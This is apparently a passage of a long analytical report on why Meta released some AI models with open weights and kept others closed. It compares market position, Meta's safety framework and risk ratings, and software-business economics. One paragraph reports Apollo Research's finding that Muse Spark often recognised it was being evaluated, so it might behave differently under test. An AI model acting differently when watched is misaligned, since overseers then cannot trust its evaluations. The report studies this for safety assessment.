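Llama 4 fits the rivals version most easily, because in April 2025 Meta trailed both its closed rivals and an open one. Artificial Analysis scored the two released models, Maverick and Scout, at 18 and 13, and classed both as non-reasoning, meaning they didn't work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the value of doing so in September 2024 with o1-preview, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open reasoning model.

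The count excludes Behemoth because Meta neither published it nor sold access to it. If Behemoth was Meta's best model in April 2025, Maverick and Scout were not, and the own-best version gains a case. But calling Behemoth Meta's best model is a stretch, because Meta's own engineers reportedly had doubts about it.

### Was Llama 3.1 405B level with its rivals?

If Llama 3.1 405B matched the leading closed models, it is a counterexample to the claim that Meta opens its best model only while it trails its competitors.

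The measurements don't support Meta's description. On WeirdML, the model matched GPT-4, which was then 16 months old, but Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) had already improved significantly on GPT-4.

The Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures lag in the usual way for each open model that beat every earlier one. The longest lag is 9.8 months, from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to DeepSeek V3 in December. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024 and must have scored lower than DeepSeek V3, which beat every earlier open model. A closed model had therefore reached Llama's level by March at the latest, so Llama was at least four months behind at release. If Llama also set a record among open models, as the WeirdML result suggests, its lag was at most 9.8 months.

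Llama 3.1 405B trailed by between four and 16 months, depending on the test, so its release doesn't refute the rivals version of the hypothesis. Meta's beliefs also matter, because the hypothesis is about the company's reasons. If Zuckerberg sincerely thought in July 2024 that the model was level with its rivals, trailing can't have been his reason for opening it. But in April 2025 he said that Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", which suggests that he didn't believe this in 2024, or had stopped believing it by then.

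### Closed while still behind

Muse Spark, by contrast, came fourth on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta did not release its weights. A defender of the rivals version can say Meta had very nearly caught up. Artificial Analysis wrote that Muse Spark "essentially closes the gap" to the frontier in one release, and a five-point deficit was small for a company whose previous models had scored 18 and 13.

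Muse Spark was further behind on some tests than its overall score suggests. On GDPval-AA, which tests realistic office work and rates models the way chess players are rated, Muse Spark scored 1427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1676. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) lists 42.5 for Muse Spark on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 76.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reports that Meta had delayed the model after it fell short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta knew at least some of this before the launch, so it can't have closed the model mistakenly believing it had caught up. It may still have expected to catch up soon, which is harder to rule out.

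The next two releases count more strongly against the rivals version. Muse Spark 1.1 came out in July and scored 51, nine points behind Claude Fable 5. Weiss (2026) noted in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta compared it with older OpenAI and Anthropic models and didn't say how it did against their newest ones. The gap was wider than the April gap had been on the scale used then. Meta still withheld the weights, even though developers could by then download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with the same score.

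Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out a week later within three points of Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August and scored 54 to Kimi K3's 57 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Meta wasn't protecting a lead in ability with either Muse Spark model. It may have been protecting methods that made them cheap to run, since Artificial Analysis estimated a cost of about $0.26 per index task for Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.37 for GLM-5.2. That would be a reason to close a model regardless of its rank.

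### Version 1.2

Muse Spark 1.2 is a problem for the own-best version. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised on 10 August to publish the model's weights in the next few weeks. If Meta had done so before the end of the month, it would have opened its best model, which would have contradicted the own-best version.

But Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, 23 days after the promise. It must have known in August that a better model was close, so it may have meant all along to open 1.2 only once 1.3 had replaced it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that on the day of the 1.3 launch, Meta still planned to release 1.2 and hadn't decided about 1.3.

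If Meta was waiting only until it had a better model of its own, it could have published 1.2's weights on 2 September, because 1.2 was no longer its best model by then. It took another six weeks. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry considerations of their own, and that work could account for some or all of the delay. The extra training could also mean that Meta would have released 1.2 in August if the model had been ready. Public information doesn't settle whether Meta was waiting for a successor or for the training to finish.

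A supporter of the rivals version could point out that Meta became less willing to promise weights over the same months as it caught up. It promised to open its best model when it was seven points behind, and was undecided at five points behind. In October, with Wonder Full two points behind, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta wasn't saying whether it would open any of the Wonder models, although Wang told her "We're still committed to open source." This is the best evidence for the rivals version in the Muse period, but it rests on three observations, and the first Muse Spark doesn't fit. Meta was also five points behind in April, when it withheld that model while hoping to open later ones.

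Whether Meta opens Muse Spark 1.3 could help distinguish the two versions. Muse Wonder has replaced it, so Meta could open it under the own-best version. Under the rivals version, Meta should keep it closed if the company now thinks it is level with its rivals. Meta didn't mention any plan for 1.3 when it announced Muse Spark Open.

### October and November

The rivals version gets one of the two October releases wrong whatever the cutoff, because they came only three days apart. Meta evidently thought it was level with its rivals, so Muse Spark Open is the release that doesn't fit. Wang told Fried that the Wonder models were "true frontier models", and Lambert ranked them behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. He put Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two and three months. Meta had already surpassed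 Muse Spark Open twice, but it was still first among American open models by a wide margin. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any Western one released before that week's models from Meta and the start-up Reflection.

Meta launched Muse Ember on 9 November as a closed model. It sells access through its paid interface at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) adds that customers can also reach the model through Muse Code, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, that Meta does not mention open weights, and that Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary.

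Ember contradicts the rivals version, because Meta closed it when even Meta's best model was at least eight points behind the leader on version 5. It doesn't contradict the own-best version, which says only that Meta *may* open a model that isn't its best, but it shows how little that version predicts. Meta opened Muse Glimmer and closed Ember, although both are small models, neither was Meta's best when it came out, and Meta used its closed flagships to make both. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Glimmer learned from data that the Muse Spark models had generated, and TrustList reports that Meta trained Ember using Wonder Full.

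Glimmer and Ember differ in ability. Glimmer scores 6 on version 5 of the index, while Artificial Analysis' *Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Ember one point below Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's flagship until October. The best open-weight models scored 32 in late October, so an open Ember would have led them all, including Muse Spark Open. Meta also sells Ember on its interface, but wasn't serving Glimmer there when it released Glimmer's weights. A rule that Meta opens only models well below its best paid product would fit both cases, but it would have been written after seeing them.

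### Months, points and rank

The result for the rivals version depends a good deal on the unit used to measure the lag, and months suit it best. Muse Spark was about two months behind, counting from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Muse Spark 1.1 was about four months behind, since it tied with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in early March. Wonder Full was probably less than six weeks behind. The only model above it, Opus 5.5, wasn't yet on the market when Artificial Analysis ranked the leaders on 2 September, though an older model could have tied with Wonder Full at 56. The Llama flagships were at least four months behind, and some were over a year behind. A dividing line at around four months would therefore put nearly every Llama flagship on the open side and nearly every Muse flagship on the closed side.

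The Llama and Muse lags are hard to compare because the Llama figures come mostly from WeirdML and the Muse figures from Artificial Analysis. For Llama 3.1 405B, which both cover, the two tests disagree by six months or more. A four-month lag is also not small for a closed model, since the best open models trail the most capable ones by three months on average on Epoch AI's separate index. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed even though it was as late as the better open models.

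When the gap is measured in index points, the number of releases that fit the hypothesis depends on the cutoff for counting Meta as behind. The rivals version fits 7 of 13 releases if any gap counts as behind, and 9 if gaps of up to five points count as level. Using the July scale for the first Muse Spark widens its gap to eight points and reduces the 9 to 8. A ten-point cutoff raises the total to 10 or 11, depending on Wonder Full's exact score on version 5. But that cutoff also makes Meta level with its rivals throughout April to October 2026. The hypothesis then amounts to the claim that Meta opened Llama and closed Muse, and it clearly fails for Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, the two times Meta opened a Muse model.

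Meta's rank among developers rose and fell during 2026. It was fourth in April, and in August it shared fourth place with SpaceXAI, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), headlined "Meta reaches the frontier", put only Anthropic's models above the strongest setting of 1.3, which Meta had so far given only to partners. That position was short-lived, as Artificial Analysis published its tests of GPT-6 Astra the next day, according to the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Wonder Full then made Meta second again, behind Anthropic, until version 5 of the index moved it below OpenAI and Google as well. The rivals version fits 8 of 13 if second place counts as level. The count goes back to 7 if only first place does, because Meta has then always been behind.

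None of this affects the own-best version, which depends only on the order of Meta's own models. That order is the same on every version of the index, so the own-best version fails on the five Llama releases and fits the eight Muse releases whatever the unit.

### What thirteen releases can show

The raw totals, 7 to 11 for the rivals version and 8 for the own-best version, are too close to favor either version. They also count the Llama releases as five decisions, although Meta made them under one policy. The eight Muse releases are more informative because Meta opened some and closed others under the same leadership within eight months.

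The rivals version fits these gaps poorly. Meta's best model trailed by seven points when the company opened Glimmer and by two when it opened Muse Spark Open. When Meta launched its five closed flagships, the gaps were five, nine, seven, five and two points. The two sets of gaps overlap almost completely. Even allowing for the changes in scale, there is no sign that Meta opened models when it was further behind.

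The own-best version fits the releases better. Five of the eight releases were Meta's best model at the time, and it closed all five. It opened two of the other three. If Meta had picked two of the eight to open at random, the chance that both would be among those three is 3 in 28, or about 11%. That is modest evidence, and it is weaker if the four Muse Spark launches were a single decision to keep flagships closed. But Siegler predicted this pattern in July 2025, nine months before the first Muse model. He expected a smaller open model, which matches Glimmer, and an older one, which matches Muse Spark Open. Because he made the prediction in advance, it deserves more weight than a cutoff chosen afterwards.

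The two versions combined can fit all thirteen releases if, until some point in 2025, Meta opened its best models while it trailed, and has since opened only models it has surpassed. This requires assuming a date for the switch, and the release record can't explain why Meta switched. Market position doesn't obviously explain it either, since Meta's new leaders were already discussing a closed flagship in mid-2025, soon after Llama 4 disappointed.

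## Do safety findings explain the closed models better than market position does?

In April 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark, without safeguards, might help people obtain chemical or biological weapons. If Meta believed this, it had a reason to keep the weights private regardless of how its models ranked. The finding explains Meta's first closed releases better than its distance from the leaders does. It doesn't explain as well why Meta published the weights of a later and probably more capable Spark in October.

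### How Meta decides whether a model is safe to release

Meta's rules are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. They cover catastrophes from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. For each, Meta lists threat scenarios, or ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, a small group with little training learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

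Meta usually starts by testing a version of the model without safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then give it a pre-mitigation rating. They rate it "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, and "high" if releasing it could. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome. They rate a model "critical" if it could contribute to a scenario while Meta is still developing it, for instance because someone stole the weights, or if it would make an otherwise impossible scenario possible and no safeguard can remove that risk.

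Meta can release a model rated high only after adding safeguards, checking that they work, and finding that the residual risk is moderate or lower. Either executive can approve the release or ask for more work. Wang is the chief AI officer, so the head of the lab that builds the models can also decide whether they are safe enough.

Meta's release plan for a model affects the model's rating and the safeguards it needs. If Meta will run the model itself, it considers attackers who can only send requests that try to trick the model into answering. If it plans to publish the weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model. Before rating such a model, Meta therefore trains it further in the dangerous field to estimate the most that anyone could get it to do.

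The cyber test shows how much this can matter. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it solves under 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge. Suppose a model solves 70% as it stands and 80% after extra training. It would pass if Meta offered it only as a chatbot, but if Meta planned to make it downloadable, it would provisionally rate the model high and hold it back until it had taken a harder set of tests.

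When Meta introduced the updated rules, it wrote that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and those it offers through an interface. The acceptable residual risk is the same for all of them, but a model has to withstand more to meet that limit if people can download it. A model can therefore be acceptable for use in WhatsApp but not for release as a download. Zuckerberg did not go that far when Patel pressed him in 2024, and by April 2026 Meta had written this into its rules.

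Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests in the BioTIER benchmark, and at least 40% when attackers use known tricks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that use those tricks. Meta says it may raise these minimums for riskier kinds of release, but it gives no separate minimum for published weights.

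Meta can release a model that passes the tests, but it doesn't have to. It says in the framework that final decisions may take other factors into account, which leaves room for commercial considerations. A safety rating can therefore explain why Meta kept a model closed, but it isn't enough to explain why Meta opened one.

### Absolute and relative tests

Meta could measure a model's danger in absolute terms, by comparing what people can do with it to what they can do without AI, or in relative terms, by comparing it to the AI they already have. In an invented example, 30% of novices can finish a dangerous laboratory task using textbooks and the internet, 45% can do it with the best existing model, and 46% can do it with a new model. The new model adds 16 percentage points over textbooks and the internet but only one point over the best existing model. A developer using the relative test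 could publish the new model in good conscience, which is why that test suits a developer that trails.

Version 1.1 of the framework, from February 2025, leaned heavily toward the relative test (Meta, 2025). It applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so it did not cover models that trailed the frontier. For a critical rating, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, by which Meta meant that the scenario would not occur without that model. If another company's model could also enable the scenario, neither model would meet the test. Meta also considered only catastrophes that nobody could bring about with existing tools.

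Llama 4 was the only Llama flagship that Meta released after adopting these rules, and it trailed both closed rivals and an open one. On a literal reading of the framework, Meta did not need to apply it to Llama 4. For 2025, at least, Meta would have released the same models whether it was following a safety rule or responding to its position against rivals, because its safety rule took into account how a model ranked against others.

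Version 2 is closer to an absolute test, though Meta relaxed the consequences of a bad rating as it tightened the conditions for one.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's own models or the most advanced ones; those at least as advanced as a model Meta has already judged dangerous; those trained with at least 10^26 operations |
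| Test for "high" | Significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Response to "high" | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Test for "critical" | Release would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent it | Continued development could substantially contribute to one, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it |
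| Response to "critical" | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Develop with safeguards |
| Catastrophes considered | Those that people cannot cause with existing tools | Those that people cannot cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI |

The last row is important because version 1.1 would have let Meta count a competitor's model as an existing tool and drop a catastrophe from its list once such a model could help cause it. Version 2 doesn't allow this. Its new definition of which models the rules cover also means that once Meta has judged one model dangerous, every later model that is equally advanced stays within the rules, however far the rest of the industry has moved on.

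The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds, because under version 1.1, Meta was also supposed to reduce a high-rated model's risk to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model.

Meta kept some of the relative approach. Both versions define an uplift study as an experiment whose control group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet, the comparison that produced one point in the invented example. Meta also compares each new model with a reference class of similar models, its own and other companies', when it anticipates risks and considers which safeguards would work. An official who wanted to approve a model that trailed the best open ones could still find support in the text.

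Meta's rewritten safety rules could explain its turn to closed models regardless of its rank. Meta adopted a stricter test for danger on 7 April 2026 and launched Muse Spark, a closed flagship, the next day. But the new lab's leaders had discussed a closed flagship in July 2025, nine months before the rules changed. Muse Spark's results under the new rules may have settled the decision, but Meta had other reasons for considering it.

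### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta reported its results in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch. It rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Muse Spark did well enough on the tests that Meta couldn't rule out that it would help someone build a weapon, though Meta had not shown that it would.

Meta rated the other two risks moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark on the first try, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Muse Spark solved none of the tasks in a test of more complex cyber operations, on which OpenAI had reported 11% for GPT-5.4. Weaker hacking ability put the model behind its rivals and also made it less dangerous, so the link between rank and safety here has an innocent explanation.

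To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and set up long-term monitoring of users who might be a threat. The product with all its safeguards refused 98% of the BioTIER requests. Meta measured 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both below the 80% it gives as its own minimum. This suggests that Meta didn't base its minimum on what rivals were doing, though it doesn't show that Muse Spark was safer overall, because Meta chose the benchmark and ran the comparison.

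Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, and anyone who holds the weights can undo refusal training. By Meta's reasoning, Muse Spark could therefore have moderate residual risk inside the Meta AI assistant and high residual risk as a download. Meta approved it for the assistant. Wang reportedly said in May that the model was not suitable for open-sourcing. The evaluation gives good grounds for that judgment, although Wang shared responsibility for assigning the rating it rests on.

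Later ratings support the same conclusion. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and Meta gave that mode the same ratings as the original. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and now let outside developers build on the model through an interface. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyber risk either, but it again judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

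The threshold explanation fits these releases better than the rivals version does. Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the leader by nine points, which the rivals version treats as a reason to open it, but a possible high rating in two fields is a reason to keep the weights private whatever the gap. The Llama models also fit the threshold explanation, if they were too weak to be dangerous, and so does Muse Glimmer, which is far less capable than any Spark. This fit is somewhat weak evidence, though, because an outsider can always suppose that a closed model was dangerous. Muse Ember's score, for example, doesn't show whether Meta kept it closed for safety or to sell access.

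Meta's comparison with models that people could already download also has a problem. Meta ran Muse Spark and three open models, which it labels only A, B and C, on tests of the high-risk skills whose absence holds back people who want to use chemical or biological weapons.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
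| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The same open model was the best of the three on every test. It beat Muse Spark on biological threats, equalled it on carrying out an operation and trailed it on chemical threats. By a purely relative standard, publishing Muse Spark would have added little risk outside chemistry, yet Meta rated the model high and withheld the weights. That decision fits the newer, more absolute wording, but it also fits a company that wanted to keep its flagship closed anyway.

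The ratings have limits. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Muse Spark, found that it recognised it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had seen before. A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. On a general test of resistance to persistent attempts to get forbidden answers, attackers succeeded 45% of the time against Muse Spark, a closed model, compared with 38% against GPT-5.4 and 32% against Claude Opus 4.6.

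### Why could Meta open a later Spark?

Muse Spark Open is the best available test of the threshold explanation, because it is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Version 1.2 was more capable overall than 1.1, and Meta had not been able to rule out a high rating for 1.1 in two fields. The model Meta published in October was therefore probably at least as dangerous before safeguards as the one it withheld in April. A fixed limit on danger before safeguards cannot explain why Meta released one and withheld the other, so either something else changed or the limit was never what kept the first model closed.

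Perhaps Meta had learned to build protections that still work once a model's weights are public. If so, it should have changed the model specifically for open release, and its tests should show that the changes hold up when others retrain the model. Meta did add extra safety training for the open release. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, this training makes the model harder to misuse on its own, without the protective systems that normally surround it. Meta also advises developers to add guardrails suited to their product.

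The guardrails replace some of the filtering and monitoring that Meta loses when other people run the model. They protect the customers of an honest company that builds an app on Muse Spark Open, but a user who wants dangerous answers will not install them and may retrain the model. Meta committed in April to considering that kind of attacker.

Refusal training alone can't get a dangerous model past that test. A model that is high risk without its refusals is still high risk as a download if a determined user can remove them. For Muse Spark Open to pass, Meta must have weakened the dangerous ability itself, made its training much harder to reverse, or come to think that the ability mattered less. Meta says only that the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured and that the model met the thresholds for release, which is consistent with any of the three.

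By October people could download stronger models than Muse Spark Open, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta may have reasoned that releasing its own model would add little risk. This explanation predicts that Meta will open a model once someone else has opened an equally dangerous one, and that Meta's evaluation will explicitly compare the two.

The earlier record counts against the safety explanation. In April, an open model already matched Muse Spark on two of the three weapons tests, and in July, GLM-5.2 had the same general score as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta kept both of its models closed. It could fairly answer that it still led in chemistry, or that general scores are a poor guide to danger. Open models may have caught up on the relevant skills between July and October.

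If the baseline account is right, part of the rivals version still holds, but with different rivals. Trailing OpenAI or Anthropic does little to reduce the extra danger of publishing a model, because those companies can refuse requests and ban users. The extra danger falls when people can already download better models, and for most of 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese. Under this rule, Meta would release the weights of any model that trailed Kimi and GLM, even if Meta led every other American company.

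**A changed standard.** Meta may have accepted a risk in October that it would have refused in April. It evaluated Muse Spark Open under the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*, whose name differs from the one used in April. The new name doesn't show that the thresholds changed. Meta had also renamed the framework in April, when it made the test for a high rating stricter.

Zuckerberg's views further support this account. In Meta's August letter, he wrote that people had been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this had rarely become a significant issue. He thought governments could more easily control physical materials than the spread of knowledge, and warned that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralisation. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

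Someone who believes all this would give less weight to a model's knowledge of biology than the April rules do, although Zuckerberg still wanted labs to keep reducing such risks. The letter is evidence of his attitude, but no published threshold from October shows that Meta's staff applied a looser one.

**Commercial choice.** Under the last explanation, Meta opened this model when it no longer needed to keep it closed, and the safety review set conditions on the release but didn't drive the decision. If so, the release would follow Meta's product calendar, and Meta would commit to it before finishing the safety work.

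Both predictions fit the fact that Meta promised the weights of 1.2 in August and released them only after launching two better models. Axios reported that the company would open "a version of" 1.2, which counts slightly in Meta's favour because it suggests that Meta already planned to alter the model first. But companies don't usually announce a release unless they expect it to pass review. Lighter regulation is an unlikely motive, at least in Europe, because the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin pointed out when Meta launched 1.3.

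More than one of these accounts can be true. Commercial choice explains why Meta opened this model and why it did so in October. It doesn't explain why Meta thought the model was safe enough, unless the review had no real chance of stopping the release. Most likely, Meta chose the timing for commercial reasons and the model did meet a safety condition, though Meta hasn't shown how. Meta's stated reason is better safeguards, but people with the weights can remove the kind it describes. The changed baseline would justify the release more convincingly, but Meta hasn't offered it as a reason.

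A detailed evaluation could settle much of this. It would need to report the model's scores on the weapons tests after further training in the dangerous field, compare them with the scores of open models available in October, and give the ratings before and after safeguards. When Meta released the weights, it published results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

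Under version 2 of the framework, Meta had committed to publish a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to update an existing report when a closed model becomes open. Meta's report on the first Muse Spark also came out after launch, but Meta could still have withdrawn that model if an outsider had found a serious mistake in the report.

### The board's new power

In April, Meta left release decisions to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The board had only a general duty to oversee product and regulatory compliance. Zuckerberg's August plan gives the independent directors a say over the safety criteria and each release. His reason, given in the letter from Meta, was that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He encouraged other labs to do something similar and suggested an industry-wide version.

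If the directors use this power, the threshold explanation will be easier to believe, because people who don't run the AI lab will have set the threshold before anyone applies it to a particular model. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so directors who blocked an important release would be defying the person who controls the votes that elect them. The plan also lets directors use safety criteria to stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but not to make it publish a safe one.

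Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 29 September, after a lunch with President Trump and the heads of other technology companies. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), citing Fox News, reported that the companies had agreed to build strong internal controls, starting with their own risk assessments and then adding outside audits. He said that the *direktioner* of all the companies would review the auditors' reports. The Danish word normally means senior management, though Zuckerberg may well have said "boards".

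Muse Spark Open came out 16 days later. It was the first Spark model whose weights Meta had published, which made it an obvious occasion to use the new procedure. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether the directors had approved the release thresholds or reviewed the model.

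## Do business reasons explain the pattern better?

A safety rule can stop Meta from publishing a model but gives it no reason to publish one. Training these models is expensive, so a company that gives one away needs something in return. Two decades before the first Llama, economists identified what a company might gain from giving away ordinary software, and their explanation includes a version of the "open when behind" hypothesis.

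### When it pays to give a product away

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, gave two conditions under which a company gains by releasing code that it could have sold. The company must expect the release to raise its profit on a complement, something people buy more of when the released product is cheap. That extra profit must also exceed what the company would have earned by selling the product. They concluded that the temptation to release is particularly strong when a company is too small to compete in the product's market or is "lagging behind the leader and about to become extinct" there.

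In this account, trailing matters because a company that is behind has few sales to lose by releasing its weights. But a company that never meant to sell its models would lose no sales by doing so, whatever its rank.

People in the software business call the first condition "commoditize your complement". Lerner and Tirole's example is Intel, whose processors are useful only with an operating system. Suppose a buyer will spend $1,000 on a computer, and $100 of that goes to Microsoft for Windows (these numbers are invented). If a free system such as Linux does the same job, the buyer has $100 left, and Intel can hope to get some of it. Meta's main complements are its apps and the advertising in them, which earned $59.36 billion in one quarter according to PPC Land, a trade site for online advertisers. Cheap AI helps people make more posts and adverts.

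A release can also hurt competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, and a free model of nearly the same quality limits what they can charge. Putting these effects together, a company gains by opening a model if

ecosystem gain + value of harm to rivals > lost sales.

The ecosystem gain is the extra profit on complements, plus benefits such as recruits, free development work and cheaper ways to run the model. Lost sales are the profits the company gives up when customers who would have paid it for access run the model themselves or rent it from another company. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

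| Invented firm | Ecosystem gain | Harm to rivals | Access profit if closed | Access profit if open | Lost sales | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing, few customers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Open (1.5 > 0.8) |
| Leading | 2.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | Closed (5.0 < 8.0) |
| Trailing, many customers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Closed (1.5 < 2.4) |
| Trailing, many customers, but with a newer model on sale | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Open (0.9 > 0.4) |

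The first two rows reproduce the rivals version of the hypothesis only because lost sales grow faster with the lead than the gains do. A leader also gains more from opening a model, since more developers want it and its release does rivals more damage. If the leading firm could earn only $5 billion from selling access and would keep $1 billion of that after opening its model, it would lose $4 billion in sales and should open the model despite being ahead. A leader that relies on advertising revenue might well be in that position.

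The trailing firm in the third row has the same rank as the one in the first, but it keeps its model closed because it has built a business selling access. Once it launches a better model, most of its customers switch, and the old model is worth more to the firm given away than sold. A company that reasons this way would behave as the own-best version predicts, even without a rule about its best model.

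*Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2009) formally models a similar trade-off for two competing software firms, one with better products than the other. Each sells a basic program with extensions and services, and can open the program, the extensions, both or neither. Opening a part lets users improve it, but also creates a free competitor. The weaker firm is generally more willing to open something, which supports the hypothesis.

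Their other results support it less. When the two firms' products are close in quality, one firm usually stays closed and the other opens part of its product. When the gap is wide, each firm worries less about losing customers to a free version, and both open part of their products. So a firm that catches up doesn't have to close everything, and a firm far ahead may open something.

Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes also found that a commercial firm tends to become more closed when it faces a free product from outsiders. If it does open something, it prefers a substitute for the free product to an add-on that would improve it. Meta's October release looks much like this. It published a model that competes with Chinese open models such as Kimi and GLM, and kept its personal agent as its own service. The analogy is loose, though, because their model is about code that users improve for everybody.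 People who retrain Meta's weights don't have to share their improvements, so Meta probably gains less from openness than the firms in the model.

### What Meta had to sell

In 2024 Zuckerberg in effect argued that open releases lost Meta almost no sales, since it didn't sell access to models. If so, even a modest ecosystem gain would justify a release. This would have been true of a leading model too, which may be why he could promise openness while predicting that Llama would lead the industry.

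That was still roughly Meta's position in October 2025. Zuckerberg told investors that he was focused on making Meta "the leading frontier AI lab" and immediately went on to describe its approach of advancing open-source AI (Meta, 2025, transcript). According to a summary of the call by LongPort, a stock-trading platform, he was also asked about the spending planned for 2026. He said that if Meta built more computing capacity than it needed, it could sell outsiders access to models or computing power, which it hadn't yet done.

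A year later Meta had several things to sell. Its paid developer interface opened in July 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta also charges one cent per picture there for its image generator. The other main product on its developer page is Muse Code, a coding agent released in August. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, which its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as a personal agent that helps people meet their goals. The Next Web reports that users get about 100 million free tokens a week, that heavier users pay for a subscription, and that Zuckerberg eventually wants a very small cut of the transactions the agent carries out. Three weeks later, Meta (2026) announced an Enterprise Platform to sell AI to businesses and recruited Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it.

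More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026) that Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, but most of those account holders may never pay for anything.

Open weights threaten some of these products more than others. The developer interface is the most exposed, because any company with enough hardware can rent out the same model at a lower price. Muse is safer, because its users are paying for a service that runs around the clock and connects to their email, and publishing its model would give competitors only one of the parts they need. Advertising is hardly exposed. So Meta may be able to sell AI and still afford to publish its weights, depending on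 how much it expects to earn from the interface compared with Muse.

Capital spending, like the interface, favours closed models. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Analysts had forecast about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Spare computing capacity is a reason to close a model, though money already spent is not, because customers who pay for access use Meta's data centres, while people who download a model usually run it somewhere else. In the August letter, Meta also said it would auction extra computing to its users, which works better if they can't easily take the same model to another host.

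Paid access gave Meta a second way to hurt its rivals. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run. Zuckerberg complained that other labs' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins". Meta and Google can subsidise their prices from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on what they charge. If Meta can force their prices down by selling cheaply, opening the weights adds less harm than it would have in 2024, and the left side of the inequality shrinks.

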